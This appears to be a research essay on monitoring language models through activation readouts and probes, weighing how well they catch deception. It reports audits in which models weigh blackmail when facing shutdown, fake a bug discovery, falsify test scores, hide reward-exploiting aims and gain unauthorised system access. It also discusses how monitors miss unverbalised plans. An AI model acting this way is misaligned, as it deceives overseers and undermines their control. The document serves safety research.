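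Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, place a similar hope in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. They recommend monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but call the method imperfect and possibly fragile. Recent findings suggest that the method is getting weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors will have to look at activations.

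The three claims don't have to be true without exception for monitoring to be worthwhile, but the exceptions add up:

share of harmful acts revealed = share that need planning × share of those planned in verbalizable states × share of those that the readout shows

If each share were 90%, the readout would reveal about 73% of harmful acts. The real figure could be a little higher, since an unplanned act may also produce a revealing word in the readout. The readout would be useful for monitoring, but it would miss too many harmful acts to serve as a guarantee.

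### "Leverage" before the first word of the reply

The best evidence for the argument comes from alignment audits, in which researchers test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where the model is an assistant with access to a company's email. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day.

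At the passage about the affair, the lens showed "leverage", "compromise" and "scandal". At the shutdown announcement, it showed "threat", "survival" and "preservation". At the last position before the model began its reply, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder".

These words are good evidence that the model had noticed an opportunity and a motive for blackmail, but much weaker evidence that it had decided to attempt it. In 180 ordinary runs over six versions of the scenario, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail, so an alarm set off by "leverage" would have been false. A readout taken before the reply also can't distinguish between runs of the same prompt, because their activations are identical up to that point.

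The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests the model may have been treating the scenario as a test. To check whether this affected its behavior, Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for 28 such tokens and ran the six versions 30 times each. The model's output called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

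The removal makes the model less likely to write words such as "fictional", and this alone might explain its effect, because a model that hasn't written that it is being tested may reason differently from then on. The ordinary runs are some evidence against this explanation. In about 52 of them the model didn't mention a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of those. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail in 7% of runs, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing no cases in 52. But the runs came from just six prompts, so they aren't independent. A better check would be to forbid the words in the output and leave the activations unchanged.

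A second method, natural language autoencoders, supports the same conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found unspoken awareness of being tested.

In another audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating system's code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. In a separate audit, the model edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

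The Claude Opus 4.5 example is more impressive because the words explained behavior that the output did not. An auditor gave the model made-up search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. When applied to the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which revealed that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection.

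Gurnee and colleagues report six audit scenarios, which are enough to show that the lens can reveal silent reasoning about deception but too few to estimate how often it would miss such reasoning.

### Two models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two models whose faults they knew in advance. MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained the first to cheat on coding tasks, which also made it misbehave more broadly. Four saved versions made it possible to follow the training:

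| Version | What the training had added | Deception words in the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary training only | Essentially none |
| After reading | Invented documents describing ways to cheat | Already substantial |
| After practice | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat | Strongest |
| After safety training | Good behaviour in chat, but not on longer coding tasks | Weaker, but still present |

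The prompts were 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for a function to check credit card numbers. The researchers made the reply begin with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the lens at that position. On requests that didn't involve code, these words appeared in none of the versions.

The second row of the table shows a problem with using such words as an alarm. The words appeared when the model had only read about cheating and had not yet practised it, so they may partly reflect what a model has read. Their rise with practice and fall with safety training suggest that they also follow the disposition to cheat, but a single readout couldn't distinguish that disposition from the effect of reading about cheating.

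Marks and colleagues had trained the second model to believe that the systems that score answers during training have certain biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. The model exploits these supposed biases and hides this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a version of the model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens didn't show them in the misbehaving model.

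In both tests, the researchers knew which words to count. Most of the second model's other top tokens were words like "chat", "assistant" and "bot", so an auditor with no suspicions might have overlooked "bias". Still, that word is a much better clue than the model's answers gave.

### Harm without a hidden plan

The claim that harmful conduct needs flexible planning is plausible for blackmail and elaborate fraud. But a flexible, harmful plan can be put into words and still look ordinary.

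In 2026, several Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The tests asked the models to attack computers, so "exploit" and "password" would probably appear in the readout even when a model behaved properly. The conduct was harmful because the computers were real. A monitor would have needed to detect the model dismissing evidence that they were real, and no single word for this comes to mind. As far as the reports above show, nobody has published a vocabulary readout of these runs, so this is a guess about what one would show.

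Models that see and move can also do harm without planning it, and even perfect monitoring of their plans would miss this harm. For example, a robot may crush a glass because it misjudges its grip, and an altered image may make a classifier mistake a stop sign for something else.

### Plans that may bypass the words

Gurnee and colleagues have some direct evidence that verbalizable states govern a model's behavior. They took 10,000 partly completed tasks, added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" to each, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on answers that reflected on ethical principles. The model then behaved more honestly when tested without any such question, and words such as "ethical" and "truth" became more active in the lens.

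They next removed the lens directions for the new words. The scores measure dishonesty, from 0 to 1:

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Following a hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Removing the words undid about 83% of the improvement on the first test and about 55% on the second. The 55% may overstate the words' role, because removing them also made the untrained model more deceptive, raising its score from 0.38 to 0.48. Most of the trained honesty therefore depended on nameable directions in the first test, but a good part of it seems not to have depended on the chosen words in the second, and there is no obvious reason why trained dishonesty should be easier to put into words.

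Gurnee and colleagues themselves decline to call J-space monitoring sufficient. They give two main reasons:

- **Practice:** A harmful behaviour that training has rewarded often enough might become as automatic as line wrapping, and leave as little trace in the lens.
- **Vocabulary:** A plan whose key concept has no single-token name may not show up clearly.

Better tools can reduce the vocabulary problem. Methods that score whole phrases already exist, and a model's developers can read activations with a verbalizer, though its individual claims are often false. Features that the model doesn't normally put into words are harder to deal with. The line-wrapping count was easy to put into words once somebody asked for it, but a monitor reads the model's normal activity, which includes no such request.

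The audits all concern models that produce text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that verbalizable states have a special role in these models because producing tokens is the only way they can act. If so, a model with other kinds of output could plan in other formats. They predict that a model able to generate images might develop a visual part of its workspace. By the same reasoning, a robot model might plan a reach as a path through space without representing it in words. The activations that sent π0.5's gripper to the plushie's old position fit this idea, but they encoded a familiar movement. Nobody has yet tested for flexible planning in a non-verbal format.

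### Subliminal learning

Even text can carry a trait that none of its words express. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove anything related to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student acquired the trait too. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way. The effect generally failed when the two models started from different base models.

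A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose that the model's liking for owls equals its second weight, and that the number it writes equals the sum of both weights. Training the teacher to like owls raises its second weight by 1, so the number it writes also rises by 1. The student starts with the original weights and learns to match that number. Gradient descent spreads the correction over every weight that affects the output:

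change in weights = learning rate × error × (1, 1) = 0.5 × 1 × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

The student's second weight rises by 0.5, which strengthens its preference for owls even though it was trained only on a number. In a different model, the weights that produce the numbers might be unrelated to owls, and the same training would not pass on the preference.

This is a clear failure of reading words in *training data*, but its implications for reading words in activations are less clear. The trait is easy to name, and once the student has it, "owl" might well appear in a readout when someone asks about animals. The pattern in the numbers that carried the trait has no name. Someone monitoring the student during training would have no reason to expect "owl" to appear, since the student in the toy example doesn't need to represent owls while it reads the numbers. People who checked the data would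 have no reason to expect it either.

Comparing a model before and after training may work better. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They test this on several models with implanted behaviours, some of them acquired by subliminal learning, and find that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours. The auditor doesn't need to know the behaviour in advance, but does need the original model, which must not have the behaviour.

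### The lens as a detector

The audits show that revealing words can appear. A monitor must also separate bad cases from harmless ones, and do it better than methods that need less computation. In one small test of this, a researcher used a released Jacobian lens on Qwen2.5-7B, set the success criterion in advance, and posted the results as an online comment. The model had learned to follow hints in its prompts without admitting it, and the detector had to identify when it did this.

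| Detector or condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 0.746 |
| Word counts from the transcript, weighted by rarity | 0.690 |
| Jacobian lens, written reasoning removed | 0.620 |
| Jacobian lens, prompts with no hint but with the same labels | 0.591 |

The lens did better than the word counts, but by less than the margin the researcher had set beforehand. So the test doesn't establish that reading activations is better than counting words in the transcript.

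The bottom row is a control, with no hint to follow and so nothing to detect. The researcher describes its score of 0.591 as chance, but the interval around it runs from 0.532 to 0.659. If the scale is the usual one, where 0.5 is chance, the lens was picking up something else about the prompts, perhaps their topic or difficulty. That would account for over a third of its lead over chance in the main test (0.091 of 0.246). The 0.620 would also be only slightly better than the control, in the condition that matters most if models stop writing out their reasoning.

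One test on one fairly small model is weak evidence, and the lens has improved since. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version called the J++ lens. It groups activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They present these as early results, and a lens that is better at finding intermediate steps such as "spider" isn't necessarily better at finding deceit.

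Denamganaï argues that a monitor that reads activations can beat one that reads only the transcript just on questions that the transcript leaves open, which makes the near-tie with word counts less surprising. If a model's text reveals that it followed a hint, the lens can add little. The same argument explains why good tests are hard to build. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text, but oversight is mostly concerned with what a model plans or intends, and there they have no known answers to check against. They can create known answers by training a model to misbehave, as in the tests above, but then they have to assume that natural misbehaviour looks similar inside the model.

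Anthropic already monitors its deployed models with systems built on tools that translate activations into text. But in the December 2026 update, Lindsey judges them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is reasonable given the published evidence. These monitors may catch problems that other methods miss, but a model may still be unsafe when they flag nothing.

### Six cases

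The blackmail audit concerns a feature that is unusually easy to put into words. Other dangers call for a number, or for a detector trained on examples:

| Feature | What would serve | What researchers have measured | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon in a photograph | A word | Readouts find the names of many ordinary objects | That "gun" reads as well as "bicycle" |
| Awareness of being tested | A few words | Removing them changed what Sonnet 4.5 did | That they appear whenever a model suspects a test |
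| Anger in a voice | A trained detector, with a word as its label | Probes recover speaking style far better than one model's own descriptions | That this holds for anger in everyday speech |
| Distance to a person | A number | Probes recover the positions of mugs in one simulated task | That the same works for people |
| Excessive grip force | A number, preferably from a sensor | Nothing on force | That activations predict it at all |
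| Adversarial image | Only a trained detector | Classifiers learn patterns that people can barely perceive | That a probe would recognise new attacks |

A weapon itself can probably be read as a word. Earlier studies read words for everyday objects, and Gurnee and colleagues read words for a face from a picture given to Sonnet 4.5. However, if a moderator asks "Is there a gun in this image?" before showing the picture, the question itself may put "gun" into the readout, as happened with the lamp. A knife also reads as "knife" whether it is in a kitchen or being used in an attack. The danger depends on how the knife relates to the people around it, and a list of words doesn't express that kind of relation.

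The evidence for awareness of being tested is better than for anything else in the table, because it includes an intervention on the words themselves. But that evidence comes from text. It is an open question whether a robot model can recognise that it is in a simulator and, if so, whether it would represent this as "simulation" or as something about the texture of the floor.

Anger is easy to name, but it is hard to get that name from a model's activations. Qwen2-Audio's descriptions mostly missed the speaking styles that probes found, and in *AudioLens* a logit lens was often wrong even when limited to a list of emotions. A trained probe is the safer choice for now, but it would need labels from many listeners and tests on new speakers. Otherwise, it might learn to detect loud voices rather than anger.

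Distance calls for a number because a safe distance depends on speed. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) = 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 metres

The word "near" covers both a person 40 centimetres from a robot, who is in danger, and one 60 centimetres away, who isn't. A probe trained on measured distances could give the number. A depth sensor would do so more directly, so the probe is mainly useful for checking whether the model has registered the person. If the sensor reads 40 centimetres and the probe reads 3 metres, something is wrong with the model even before the robot moves.

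The same division of labour suits grip force. A sensor in the gripper can stop a dangerous squeeze without interpretability, but only after it has begun. A probe might warn of the squeeze before contact, if the model predicts the force at all.

A readout in words could falsely reassure someone checking how a model handles an adversarial image. If an imperceptible change makes the model treat a dog as a cat, the readout may well show "cat", which matches the model's wrong answer. A detector trained on altered images could recognise the usual kinds of change. But an attacker with a copy of the detector can look for a change that fools both it and the model, so the detector would need retraining as attacks develop.

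### Detecting a danger without naming it

The table suggests a reply to worries about vocabulary, which is that safety depends on detecting a feature, and this doesn't require naming it. If a probe reliably activates before a robot crushes something, it hardly matters that nobody can say in words what the probe responds to.

AI developers already work this way. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitoring system whose first layer is activation probes. The later layers are a model that reviews flagged activity, an agent that investigates it, further automated investigation, and finally people.

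The later layers are necessary because harmful actions are rare. If 100 of every million actions are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 90 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms will be real. Someone has to sort the real alarms from the false ones, and words are useful again at this stage. If an alarm comes with the words "fake" and "fraud", the reviewer knows where to look, which they wouldn't from a score of 0.97 alone.

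The reply also has a more basic limit, because someone must think of a danger and collect examples of it before training a detector. A probe for anger needs recordings that people have labelled as angry, and a probe for crushing needs examples of things getting crushed. Such examples are expensive to collect for grip force, but they don't exist for a kind of deception that no model has yet shown, and staged examples may not resemble the real thing.

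Shone and Dunlap detect harmful text without using labelled examples. They choose neurons by looking at the passages that activate them most, at automated descriptions and at Jacobian lens readouts, then use those neurons as detectors. These generally find harmful text better than keyword search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone still has to decide what to look for, and because the method replaces labelled examples with a description of the target, it depends on names more than a probe does.

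An alarm that recorded a model's normal activations and flagged whatever lay far from them would need neither labels nor names. But a new accent, a rare breed of dog and a first attempt at sabotage are all unusual, so the alarm would go off constantly in any system that meets new situations. It would also miss a danger that had been present since training, because that danger would count as normal.

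Unlike a trained detector, such as a probe for anger, a list of top words can reveal something the reader wasn't looking for. The word "injection" appeared as Opus 4.5 read the invented search results, without anyone having to build a detector for prompt injection first. This works only for dangers that the vocabulary covers. If a robot has a harmful habit that no word describes and that nobody has thought to label, a vocabulary readout won't reveal it and there will be no probe for it either. People would most likely find out by watching what the robot does.
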